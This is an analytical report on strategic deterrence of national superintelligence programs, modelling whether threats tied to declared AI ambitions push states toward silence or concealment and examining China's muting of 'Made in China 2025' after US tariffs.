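# Deterrence Triggered by Declared AI Ambitions and the Incentive to Conceal

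## What does it mean to threaten a state for its declared AI ambitions?

Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening to make it fail or to respond with harm that outweighs the gain. Governments have used it for decades against invasion and nuclear attack. Since 2025 some strategists have argued for extending it to artificial intelligence, so that a state trying to build superintelligence (AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Such a threat needs a trigger, the observation that sets off the response. A rival might react to a datacenter, to a type of research inside it, or to a public statement of what a government or company wants its AI program to achieve. Such a statement is a declaration, and a threat triggered by one is a declaration-keyed threat. A state can escape this kind of threat by saying less, without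 changing what it builds.

### Deterrence, red lines and verification

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades an adversary that an action will not work, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty for it. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, consider both as ways to protect AI programs from attack. Karl Mueller, one of the contributors, counts hardening a datacenter as denial and threatening to retaliate against its attacker as punishment. A state pays for most denial in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Punishment can cost little until the state has to carry it out, which is one reason an adversary may doubt the threat. Mueller adds that if an attempt costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success can justify trying, so denial may not deter it.

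A red line is a trigger that the deterring state has announced to the rival it wants to deter. Mueller thinks an explicit line can make a threat more believable, but it also shows the rival how close it can safely come. If the deterring state keeps its trigger secret, the rival has to guess what it is.

Verification means checking, by inspection, monitoring or intelligence, whether a state is doing what it claims or has agreed to do. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mention location checks and datacenter inspections with AI assistance in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. These could one day supplement ordinary spying. Both would be difficult because civilian and military AI look much alike.

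### The MAIM proposal

The best-known plan for deterring AI programs is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, models the name on Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

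The argument starts from a dilemma described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and endangers every state, including itself, if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

The danger from a state that keeps control depends on its having a very large lead. In an essay answering critics of the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja describe how such a lead might arise. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. They think the most likely route is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research in which AI systems design their successors. A recursion could turn a lead of months into one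 that rivals could not close. By their account, most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to interfere. They do not expect promises to reassure rivals, and give the example that Russian leaders would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends.

Interference would come in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. The lowest step is espionage, which intelligence agencies already conduct against rivals' technology. The next steps are covert operations that spoil a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), then cyberattacks on datacenters, then physical destruction. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney extends the ladder to assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear detonations, but judges the harsher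 measures far less likely than the milder ones. Under MAIM, a state also uses a mild step to warn its rival that worse will follow if the rival carries on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose measures to keep escalation from ending in war, such as building datacenters away from cities and making AI infrastructure more transparent to rivals.

MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial: the saboteur strikes before the project succeeds instead of retaliating afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear program. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, objected that the threat might not deter at all, since a state loses its program whether it halts the work or suffers the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to divert resources from research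 to protection. That seems right, though it makes MAIM more a way of slowing and steering a determined rival than of stopping one.

The likelihood of the whole chain of events is a matter of judgement. Delaney estimates it at about 25 percent by multiplying the probabilities of three premises, with the second and third conditional on what comes before. The premises are that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence (70 percent), that China will then attack American AI development hard enough to delay it by at least six months (60 percent), and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

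Other analysts doubt the fear behind this chain. James Fearon, also in the Kreps and colleagues volume, expects well-protected nuclear forces to survive whatever advanced AI can do to them, so a state with a large AI lead still could not safely invade a nuclear power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, none of which would give anyone absolute dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. Even if all of them are correct about the technology, leaders act on their beliefs, which they form partly from what their rivals say. Mueller argues that beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the pace of progress.

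### Words, activities and facilities

A state can threaten a rival over what the rival owns (such as chips and datacenters), what it does (such as automating AI research), or what it says it wants.

Facilities are easy to monitor because they are large and slow to change, but their purpose is often unclear. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a surge in its AI program, when the government is actually preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. An activity such as an intelligence recursion is much closer to the danger that worries rivals, but it is harder to observe because it happens inside the building. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the proposal's red lines unclear and unmonitorable. A declaration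 addresses purpose directly and anyone can read it, but a state can stop making it without changing anything physical.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose sabotage to deter an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", not to punish a state for declaring that ambition. Their example of a red line is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja go as far as arguing that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, though they do not mean that announcing this aim would.

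The proposal still takes a state's aims into account, because a bid for dominance involves a purpose. The MAIM paper calls for states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable use. But the same datacenter could serve a chatbot business or a program to dominate other states, and an overhead photograph would not show which.

A state's declared purpose can matter before there is any facility to photograph, as a recommendation to the US Congress illustrates. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress set up, published an annual report with 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as AI as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains. The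 commission also wanted multiyear contracting authority and funding for AI, cloud and datacenter companies, according to the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024). It published the program's purpose before Congress had agreed to create the program, whereas the original Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bomb, was a secret crash program, as The Washington Times (2024) noted.

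The commission could only advise, and it wrote of AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. Still, Beijing could learn what the commission hoped for by reading what it wrote, without satellite surveillance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include the stated goal of a proposed American superintelligence project among the reasons the project would alarm China.

Hendrycks and Khoja similarly quote company leaders as evidence that most of the leading AI companies plan for a recursion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that a temporary lead could turn into a durable advantage, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote about doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Neither remark is a trigger under MAIM, but both make a worried government think it more likely that an activity worth deterring will follow.

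How much such declarations should raise the odds is debatable. Mueller points out that AI companies have strong incentives to talk up their technology to attract investment, and that the US government has a relatively small voice beside theirs. Delaney notes that private American companies make many of the key decisions about AI development, so treating the United States as one actor with one intention is a simplification. A foreign analyst may learn little about national policy from a chief executive's prediction. Mueller expects actions to matter more than words when the two conflict, but warns that foreign audiences can nearly always find some action or phrase that fits their existing suspicions.

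A threat triggered by a declaration alone is therefore a limiting case. In practice, a declaration matters mostly because it changes how a rival interprets facilities it can already see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese analysts observe a huge American datacenter and put the chance that it belongs to a bid for superintelligence at 10 percent. They also think that 80 percent of states making such a bid would announce it, while 20 percent of states not making one would announce it anyway, to impress voters or investors. By Bayes' rule, an announcement raises the chance of a bid to about 31 percent, and the lack of one lowers it to about 3 percent. If China's leaders would order sabotage at 25 percent, the announcement determines whether they order it, even though nobody threatened to punish the announcement itself and the datacenter is the same in both cases.

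### Silence and concealment

A government that wants to stay below such a threshold can stay silent about its goals while leaving its facilities and staff as visible as before. Or it can conceal the program by hiding its facilities, staff, spending or results, which is a very different undertaking.

A state can conceal its AI ambitions simply by changing its vocabulary. Its ministers can talk about productivity instead of superintelligence while datacenter construction continues on schedule. Arnold's AI Frontiers essay draws a similar contrast between the major American AI companies, which have all named AGI or superintelligence as their goal, and China's top companies, which describe their ambitions in the language of a national strategy for AI leadership by 2030. The Chinese companies' wording doesn't hide any equipment, and it isn't evidence that they fear sabotage, since they have plenty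 of domestic reasons to echo national strategy.

Mueller lists concealment among the standard defences against a preventive attack, because an attacker cannot aim well at what it cannot find. Mazarr would have the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure as one element of a wider resilience program. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the datacenters behind the most advanced models are so large, and give off so much heat, that a state cannot easily put them underground. A state can also conceal results by falsely reporting less progress than its program has made.

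A threat triggered by declarations gives a state an immediate reason to stay silent but only an indirect reason to hide anything, while a threat against facilities gives it a reason to hide them, whatever its leaders say in public. Concealment is also more likely than silence to be taken as a sign of hostility. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state which hardens its program and refuses demands for transparency, even as rivals escalate, would give those rivals ample confirmation of hostile intent. Silence about long-term goals is too common to have that effect by itself. It might still lead to concealment, for instance if officials began to classify budgets and research plans because the documents stated the aim, but that would be a further step that needs its own evidence.

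### The reward for silence and the value of warning

Critics can argue that threatening states over their declared AI ambitions encourages them to hide those ambitions. If an announcement brings a risk of sabotage, a government can stop making announcements and continue the program, leaving the rival that made the threat knowing less about it. Several analysts come close to this argument when discussing threats against AI programs in general. Delaney observes that if the United States expected Chinese attacks and expected to back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Arnold thinks each side would have strong incentives for extreme secrecy, and that a Chinese campaign to understate its progress would be a rational way to avoid sabotage. Mazarr quotes with approval a summary of Mazarr's own proposal, written by ChatGPT, that faults threats of disruption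 for encouraging secrecy. The case against threats triggered by declarations extends this reasoning to a government's public statements, which are easier to change than any other part of its program.

The opposing view is that states should take account of their rivals' declared aims, partly because declarations are easy to monitor. A published plan only has to be translated, whereas inspections require permission and spying takes years. Plans can also appear early. Arnold dates close American monitoring of Chinese AI to about 2015, when China's leaders issued the industrial plan Made in China 2025, and a dedicated AI development plan followed in 2017. On this view, a government that ignored a rival's stated aims would lose time in which it could ask questions, open talks or direct its intelligence agencies to the right buildings. It would be left to interpret chips and datacenters whose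 purpose is unclear. Declarations can be insincere, since a state can easily exaggerate or understate its aims. But a warning can be useful without proving that a bid is under way, if it gives a government reason to look more closely while it still has choices other than sabotage and acceptance.

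## When does a threat make silence the better choice?

Announcing that it wants superintelligence helps a government raise money, recruit researchers, attract allies and win votes. The announcement may also make a rival more likely to attack the program. Silence is the better choice when the added risk of attack outweighs those benefits.

### The price of a declaration

Let b be the benefit of declaring and L the loss the state would suffer in an attack. Let pD be the probability of an attack if the state declares its aim, and pS the probability if it builds the same program and says nothing about the aim. A state that declares can expect b − pD × L, and a silent one can expect −pS × L. Declaring is the better choice only if

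b > (pD − pS) × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss from a declaration. It depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so even a frightening threat gives no reason for silence if the rival would attack an ambitious program whatever its government said. Such a threat might persuade the state to abandon the program, but it would not change what the state says about the program.

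Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would do 100 units of harm and that a silent state faces a 5 percent chance of one. Of every 100 states, 30 are ambitious and the other 70 never declare. Among the ambitious states, the benefit of declaring is spread evenly from 0 to 20 units, because some need voters and investors more than others. Only a few countries could attempt superintelligence, so the hundred states are best understood as a hundred possible versions of one rival.

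| Attack probability after declaring | Price of declaring | Ambitious states that declare | Chance that a silent state is ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 30 of 30 | 0% |
| 15% | 10 | 15 of 30 | about 18% |
| 25% | 20 | 0 of 30 | 30% |

The 18 percent comes from 15 ambitious states among the 85 silent ones. In the top row, the rival can identify every ambitious state from its announcements. In the bottom row, it knows only that 30 percent of states are ambitious, which it already knew. Every row has 30 ambitious programs. The silenced states lose the benefit of declaring, which may slow a program that depended on it, but none of them has to stop.

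The benefit b of a public declaration should include only what a state cannot get in private. A government with a large classified budget can tell its funders privately what it wants, so it gains little from declaring it publicly. A threat will tend to silence such governments first, while those that depend on open debate and private investment continue to declare their ambitions.

### How much safety silence could buy

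Multiplying the first two of Delaney's rough estimates for MAIM gives a 42 percent chance that China would attack American AI development hard enough to delay it by six months. Delaney suggested that if the United States expected to be attacked and to back down, it should choose "to not (visibly) race".

The threat works if it keeps the United States from racing, but if the United States only hides its racing, the danger that worried China remains and China has less warning of it. Washington's choice between stopping and hiding depends partly on how much of the 42 percent it could escape by changing how its program looks. Delaney's figures don't show how much, because they describe China's reaction to American AI development, whatever American leaders say about it.

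Some of Delaney's other points suggest that silence alone would add little safety. China has strong reasons to watch American AI closely, and American projects are probably not secure enough to stop it from following their technical progress. If Chinese intelligence already knows what the laboratories are doing, pS will be close to pD. Delaney also thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Officials who share that doubt might dismiss an American declaration as hype, which would keep pD low. If silence lowered the probability of an attack by only 5 percentage points, from 42 to 37 percent, three quarters of the ambitious states in the example would still declare.

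A government acts on its own estimate of these probabilities, which may be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that MAIM can work only if the main governments already believe in it, meaning that each expects a substantial risk of sabotage or escalation if it pushes ahead. The same is true of a threat against declarations, because a government that has not heard the threat, or thinks it is a bluff, will expect no penalty for declaring its ambitions.

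A threat can still deter a government that does not know exactly what would trigger it. Delaney points out that nobody has specified what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia is still more cautious than it would be if incursions went unpunished. A vague threat might even suppress more speech than a precise one, because a government that does not know which phrases alarm its rival may avoid harmless ones too.

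### Sincere declarations and boasts

Every declaration in the example so far is sincere, but real governments and companies also boast. If a declaration brings no extra risk of attack, it is cheap talk, meaning that sincere and insincere speakers can both make it without penalty.

Suppose 20 of the 70 unambitious states would gain by boasting about superintelligence. Their benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 10, lower than for the ambitious states because these 20 have no superintelligence program to fund or staff. They would also lose 100 in an attack, since their economies rely on their datacenters. The remaining 50 states never declare.

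| Attack probability after declaring | Sincere declarations | Boasts | Chance that a declaration is sincere | Chance that a silent state is ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 20 | 60% | 0% |
| 10% | 22.5 | 10 | 69% | 11% |
| 15% | 15 | 0 | 100% | 18% |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | no declarations | 30% |

As the penalty rises, boasters are the first to stop declaring their ambitions because they gain less from declaring them. The remaining declarations then become more credible, and silence becomes less reassuring. When the penalty reaches 15 percent, a rival can believe every declaration, but half of the ambitious states no longer make one. Raising the penalty further silences only states that would have declared sincerely.

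The economics paper *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses a more general form of this effect, in which a speaker addresses two listeners at once. One of its examples is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it rich, so that they give it a high credit rating, and its union to think it poor, so that the union demands less pay. Neither can trust what the firm says in private. When both are listening, the firm's incentives to overstate and understate its wealth can cancel out, which makes its public statements credible. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

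An AI developer is in a similar position if investors and a foreign government both hear its announcements. It wants investors to think its program is ambitious and the foreign government to think it is modest. Its public claims are credible if the gains from investors outweigh the added risk of attack for a developer that is truly ambitious, but not for one that is exaggerating.

Farrell and Gibbons also describe the opposite case, subversion, in which a speaker could be honest with one audience in private but cannot be once a second audience is listening. They suggest that treaty negotiations might turn into posturing if every statement were public. A heavy threat could have the same effect on AI policy, with ministers telling their funders in closed session what they no longer dare to say in parliament. Foreign governments and the ministers' own citizens would then learn less, though the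 funders would stay well informed.

Whether boasters stop declaring before sincere states do also depends on how much they have to lose. Suppose a boaster would lose only 40 in an attack because it has little for a saboteur to destroy. When the attack probability after declaring is 15 percent, declaring adds 4 to its expected loss, and 12 of the 20 boasters still declare. Only 56 percent of declarations are sincere, down from 60 percent with no penalty. At 25 percent, four boasters still declare but no sincere states do, so every remaining declaration is false.

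Which version is more realistic depends on the form of the attack. A strike on a country's datacenters would hurt a boastful state with a big commercial AI industry about as much as a sincere one, but sabotage of a particular training run does not hurt a state that has no such run. MAIM would normally begin with milder, more targeted steps like sabotage, so they may do little to discourage boasting.

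### Vague statements and suspicious silence

States can also choose how precisely to speak. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, after which the receiver chooses an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, messages are more informative when the two sides want more similar things. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that the sender can reveal everything when interests coincide, while the message carries no useful information when they are directly opposed.

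To apply this to AI, suppose a state's ambition lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. A rival chooses how strongly to respond, also from 0 to 1, and wants its response to match the state's ambition. The state wants to be taken seriously, but would like a response 0.1 weaker than the one the rival would choose if it knew the state's ambition. The most informative outcome has only two messages. States below 0.7 call themselves modest, and the rival responds at 0.35, the middle of that range. States above 0.7 admit to being ambitious, and the rival responds at 0.85. A state at exactly 0.7 has no preference between the messages, because its ideal response of 0.6 is halfway between 0.35 and 0.85.

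If the state wants a response 0.2 weaker, the dividing line moves up to 0.9, and nearly every state claims to be modest. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the rival learns nothing from any message. A state that wants no sabotage, however ambitious it is, differs from its rival by even more than that. The rival can still learn from what such a state says if declaring brings a separate benefit, as in the examples with b, because only some states will give that benefit up.

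Cheap-talk theory assumes that speakers can lie freely, while disclosure theory assumes that they can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can check their claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these assumptions as two extremes of a continuum.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller who knows how many apples, from zero to 100, are in a box. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". The buyer reads "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Every seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman whose customers treat anything he withholds as bad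 news.

If governments could prove how ambitious their AI programs were, the least ambitious would do so first, to escape suspicion. The next least ambitious would then stand out among the silent states and have to follow. The process would continue until a rival could safely assume that any state still silent had the most ambitious kind of program. Silence would then offer no protection, because pS would have risen to equal pD.

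A weaker version of this suspicion can arise even without proof. The earlier examples kept pS at 5 percent however suspicious silence became. Suppose instead that the rival attacks a declared state with a probability of 25 percent, and a silent state with a probability of 5 percent plus half the chance that the state is ambitious. In the first example, with no boasters, nearly half of the ambitious states now declare, up from none. A silent state is about 19 percent likely to be ambitious and faces about a 14 percent chance of attack. The rival regains many of its warnings, but the 70 unambitious states face nearly three times their previous risk of attack.

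Silence about AI goals should worry a rival less than a blank label worries Grossman's buyer, partly because goals are harder to verify. Grossman contrasts facts anyone can check, such as the number of apples, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily check. A promise not to pursue superintelligence is much closer to the doctor's claim. Inspectors might confirm what a datacenter is running this month, but they cannot inspect an intention, so a government with modest goals cannot easily prove that it differs from an ambitious one.

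Milgrom's result also requires the customer to know when the salesman is holding something back. A government may have nothing to hold back because its ministers disagree or have not decided what they want from AI. If a rival cannot tell an undecided government from a secretive one, an ambitious government can pass as undecided.

Governments can also disclose selectively instead of staying silent. In another version of Milgrom's model, the customer can absorb only a limited number of facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A government could likewise publish plenty about medical AI and safety testing but leave out its most advanced research. A careful rival would assume that anything left out is no more reassuring than the least reassuring item published, but that still leaves a wide range of possibilities.

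People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable private information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what was withheld unless they received repeated feedback. Intelligence analysts are probably warier than the participants, but they would get little feedback on whether a silent state was bidding for superintelligence, because there would be so few cases.

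### Deliberate ambiguity

A government can refuse to settle the question either way. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study this choice for weapons of mass destruction. They open with Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove outside doubts because he thought revealing this weakness would encourage his enemies to attack. They also quote a North Korean official who worried instead that a statement of strength would provoke an attack. The official told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against the North if they went home and reported that it already had nuclear weapons.

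In the model, a big power faces a small power that may be armed. The small power first decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove who prefers peace, a hawk who prefers war, or an opportunist who would attack an unarmed country but not an armed one. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is a "crazy" type who might, for instance, share weapons with terrorists.

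Doubt about whether the small power is armed protects it from opportunists. Suppose an opportunist would gain 2 from an attack but lose 10 if the small power is armed. Leaving aside the crazy type, the attack pays only if the chance that the small power is armed is below 20 percent. A country with no weapons is safe as long as its enemy thinks the chance is higher than that.

If the small power's true strength always becomes known, it loses this protection. Baliga and Sjöström focus on cases where weapons are cheap enough that an exposed small power will always try to get them. With ambiguity, a normal leader may decide not to try, if the weapons are not too cheap. If they are expensive enough within this range, every type of big-power leader prefers ambiguity to full disclosure, because it makes the small power less likely to arm. But ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack an armed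 country they would have left alone had they known about its weapons.

Grossman's reasoning about apples fails here because disclosing weapons also sends a signal about intentions. An armed country that shows its weapons might scare off opportunists, but it might also convince the big power that its leader is crazy and has to be stopped. The country therefore hides capabilities that inspectors could verify, because it fears sending a bad signal about its intentions, which nobody can verify.

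Demands for inspections can also backfire. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, when the big power speaks first, a tough message leads the small power to reveal any weapons it has. But it also makes the small power more likely to seek weapons, because it expects to lose the protection it gets from doubt about whether it has them. Only opportunists, who fall between hawks and doves, send the tough message, since they need the information to decide what to do. Hawks and doves have already decided, so both send a conciliatory message, which discourages arming. This works only if the small power does not think a conciliatory message is too likely to come from a hawk.

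The parallel with AI is closest on the benefits of publicity. Baliga and Sjöström note that weapons can bring prestige only if others know about them, and that ambiguity would collapse if prestige mattered too much. Similarly, an ambitious AI state will keep declaring its ambitions despite a threat if b is large enough.

Their more hopeful result, that ambiguity reduces arming, is harder to apply to AI because it depends on an opportunist who attacks the weak. Under MAIM, the saboteur attacks a program because it might succeed, so a country far behind in AI gains no safety by hinting at ambition. A leading country has good reason to look ordinary, but staying silent protects its program without giving it a reason to stop. The result might apply to a trailing country that feared coercion by the leader, since that country might build faster if inspectors revealed how far behind it was.

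The model also explains little about declarations themselves. The small power never states its intentions, because a crazy leader would have no reason to admit to being crazy.

### When a state also hides its program

Silence is cheap compared with program concealment, and a silent state has to decide separately whether to hide its program too. Let h be the cost of hiding, pV the probability of an attack on a visible program and pH the probability for a hidden one. Hiding is worthwhile only if

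h < (pV − pH) × L

If a rival reacts only to what a state says, a silent state already avoids the threat, and hiding its datacenters would gain it nothing. In the example, a silent state still faces a 5 percent chance of attack for other reasons. Even if that entire risk came from what the rival could see, perfect concealment would save at most 5, and hiding a large datacenter would probably cost far more.

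A state's silence may not conceal its goal, because a rival can look for other evidence. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* predicts that spies will identify AI developers' projects, gather information on their scientists' professional activities, and monitor workplace communications and personal devices. A government might stop mentioning superintelligence while its budget still funds a laboratory for fully automated AI research, or while its recruiters still hire specialists in it. If the rival would respond the same way however it learned of the goal, the state gains nothing from silence unless it also hides the other evidence.

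The same threat could push one program into secrecy and leave another completely open, depending on how hard each is to hide. Suppose an attack would do a state 100 units of harm. If its words or buildings make its ambition obvious, it faces a 25 percent chance of attack, and complete secrecy would reduce this to 10 percent. Secrecy then prevents 15 units of expected harm, but the state loses the benefit of declaring (b) and takes on the burden of hiding (h). If b is 8 and h is 4, the state will choose secrecy, because the combined loss of 12 is less than the 15 it avoids. If it had to build underground and h were 50, it would stay visible, and it might as well declare its aim and gain the 8 units.

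Most states would probably start with whatever is easy to hide. Classifying a budget line or restricting a research team's publications is much easier than moving a datacenter. Each such step makes sense if the reduction in the risk of attack outweighs the drawbacks, even when hiding the whole program would not make sense.

Even a threat against declarations alone can gradually lead states to conceal their programs. States first stop declaring their ambitions, which in the first example raises the chance that a silent state is ambitious from zero to 30 percent. The rival can no longer learn their aims from declarations, so it has more reason to search budgets, hiring and facilities, and to act on what it finds. Once these can also trigger a response, states have a direct reason to hide them. The rival could prevent this last step by promising to react only to declarations, but it would have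 little reason to keep that promise because the program itself is what worries it.

Concealment can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Suppose a hidden program faces a 5 percent chance of attack while it stays hidden and 40 percent once a rival discovers it, because the secrecy looks like proof of hostile intent. With a one-in-seven chance of discovery, the overall risk of attack is the 10 percent given above. If the chance of discovery were above 57 percent, the program would be safer in the open, where the risk of attack is 25 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a worse possibility, in which one side starts hiding its work and the other mistakenly concludes that a particular datacenter is training the most advanced system yet. The mistaken side then considers firing missiles at the site, which would risk nuclear escalation.

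Delaney notes that even if mutual threats did restrain both sides for a while, one of them might secretly attempt a breakout to superintelligence. Each would feel pressure to break out first unless it was confident that the other was complying. Delaney therefore thinks the arrangement's stability would depend crucially on verification, which concealment makes harder.

States may hide their AI programs for reasons that have little to do with threats. *The Manhattan Trap (2025)* argues that racing to superintelligence without provoking a preemptive attack would require very high levels of secrecy, which would make the threat a cause of concealment. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* predicts that racing itself will promote secrecy. A laboratory that fears theft has good reason to guard its results even if nobody threatens to sabotage it, and its h may be below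 zero. To attribute a program's secrecy to a threat, an analyst would have to show that the state hid more than it would have without the threat.

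## What happened when China was penalized for announced technology plans?

Testing whether threats cause secrecy requires a case in which a government spoke openly about its plans, was penalized, and then changed its words or its program. China had several such cases after 2015. The penalties were tariffs, prosecutions and trade restrictions rather than sabotage, but journalists and researchers followed the sequence closely. The best-documented case is the industrial plan Made in China 2025.

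### A plan with published targets

China's cabinet, the State Council, launched Made in China 2025 in May 2015 to turn China from a large manufacturing country into an advanced one. The plan covered ten sectors, including semiconductors, robotics, aircraft, electric vehicles and medical devices, and called for China to supply 70 percent of its own core components and basic materials by 2025. An advisory body then published a technical roadmap, usually known as the Green Book. The staff paper *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts more than 250 targets in the Green Book. The Chinese government has called the roadmap non-binding, but a vice premier endorsed it, and most analysts treat it as semi-official.

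The U.S. Chamber of Commerce translated the Green Book in late 2015 and shared it with companies, governments and research institutes, according to its 2026 report *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy*. In 2016 and 2017, the Berlin think tank MERICS, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China and the U.S. Chamber each published a critical assessment.

Senior Chinese officials defended Made in China 2025 in public for the first time after the European Chamber criticized it, according to Chen's *"Made in China 2025" Unmade?*, a study for the Chicago think tank MacroPolo. They stopped talking about the plan only after the United States threatened tariffs.

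### The tariffs and the gag order

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) investigated Chinese technology policy under Section 301, the part of American trade law that deals with unfair foreign practices.

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | USTR publishes its findings, which mention Made in China 2025 116 times |
| 3 April | USTR proposes tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods |
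| 2–4 May | Trade talks end without a deal |
| 17 May | Coverage of the plan in China's main official media almost stops |
| 15 June | USTR issues its revised tariff list |
| 6 July | A 25 percent tariff takes effect on the first $34 billion of goods |

USTR's *Section 301 Product List Fact Sheet* gave two reasons for the tariffs. It accused China of coercing American companies into handing over technology, and it objected to China's declared ambitions, citing its "stated intention of seizing economic dominance" in advanced sectors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *First Section 301 Tariffs Effective on July 6* (2018) explains that officials added 284 product categories, worth about $16 billion, to the tariff list because they benefited from Chinese industrial policies including Made in China 2025.

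Chen measured the Chinese reaction by collecting every article in seven outlets that named the plan, from its first mention in June 2014 to the end of June 2019. The two Chinese outlets, the state news agency Xinhua and the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, published 2,542 of these articles, and five American outlets published 433. The Chinese outlets ran more than 1,400 articles from 2015 to 2017, but only about 40 in the year after 17 May 2018. Chen counted an article twice if both Chinese outlets ran it, which raises the totals but cannot explain the fall.

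Reuters' *Facing US blowback, Beijing softens 'Made in China 2025' message* separately counted more than 140 mentions of the phrase in Xinhua's Chinese-language news in the first five months of 2018, and none from 5 June until the report appeared late that month. At the earlier rate of nearly one a day, those three weeks would have had close to 20. Three state-media journalists told Reuters that they had been instructed not to use the phrase, but two others had received no such instructions. Chen also cites a leaked directive from June 2018 in which propaganda officials repeated an earlier order not to report on the plan.

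Chinese officials also changed how they described the plan to foreigners. A Western diplomat told Reuters that they now called its most contentious parts proposals by academics, and that some thought the government had been wrong to promote it so loudly. The diplomat still expected China to continue the plan, saying, "They won't stop doing it."

Silence did not avert the tariffs, which took effect seven weeks after the coverage stopped. American negotiators had asked China to end its subsidies to the industries in the plan, and dropping a phrase did not change those subsidies. The probability of a penalty was about the same whether China talked about the plan or stayed silent.

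Chen explains the silence as a "concession in perception", a gesture that gave the Americans something without weakening the policy. The same week that coverage stopped, President Trump announced relief for ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that the United States had cut off from American components, though Chen cautions that the timing may be a coincidence. The phrase began to reappear in Chinese media in May 2019, just after another round of trade talks collapsed. That fits a bargaining gesture better than an attempt to hide, since a government trying to escape notice would be unlikely to revive the phrase when relations got worse.

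### The policy after the phrase disappeared

China continued its "Made in China 2025" industrial policy, as its public documents showed. In July 2018, Caixin Global's *China Sticks to High-Tech Overhaul, Despite Drawing U.S. Ire* described an official report that directed state capital towards industries in the plan. That December, Beijing left the plan's name out of its guidelines for local governments but kept preferential funding for "industrial transformation and upgrading", according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing no longer requires local governments to work on 'Made in China 2025'*. The US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, had noticed that China was talking about the plan less, but said "that doesn't mean they've dropped it."

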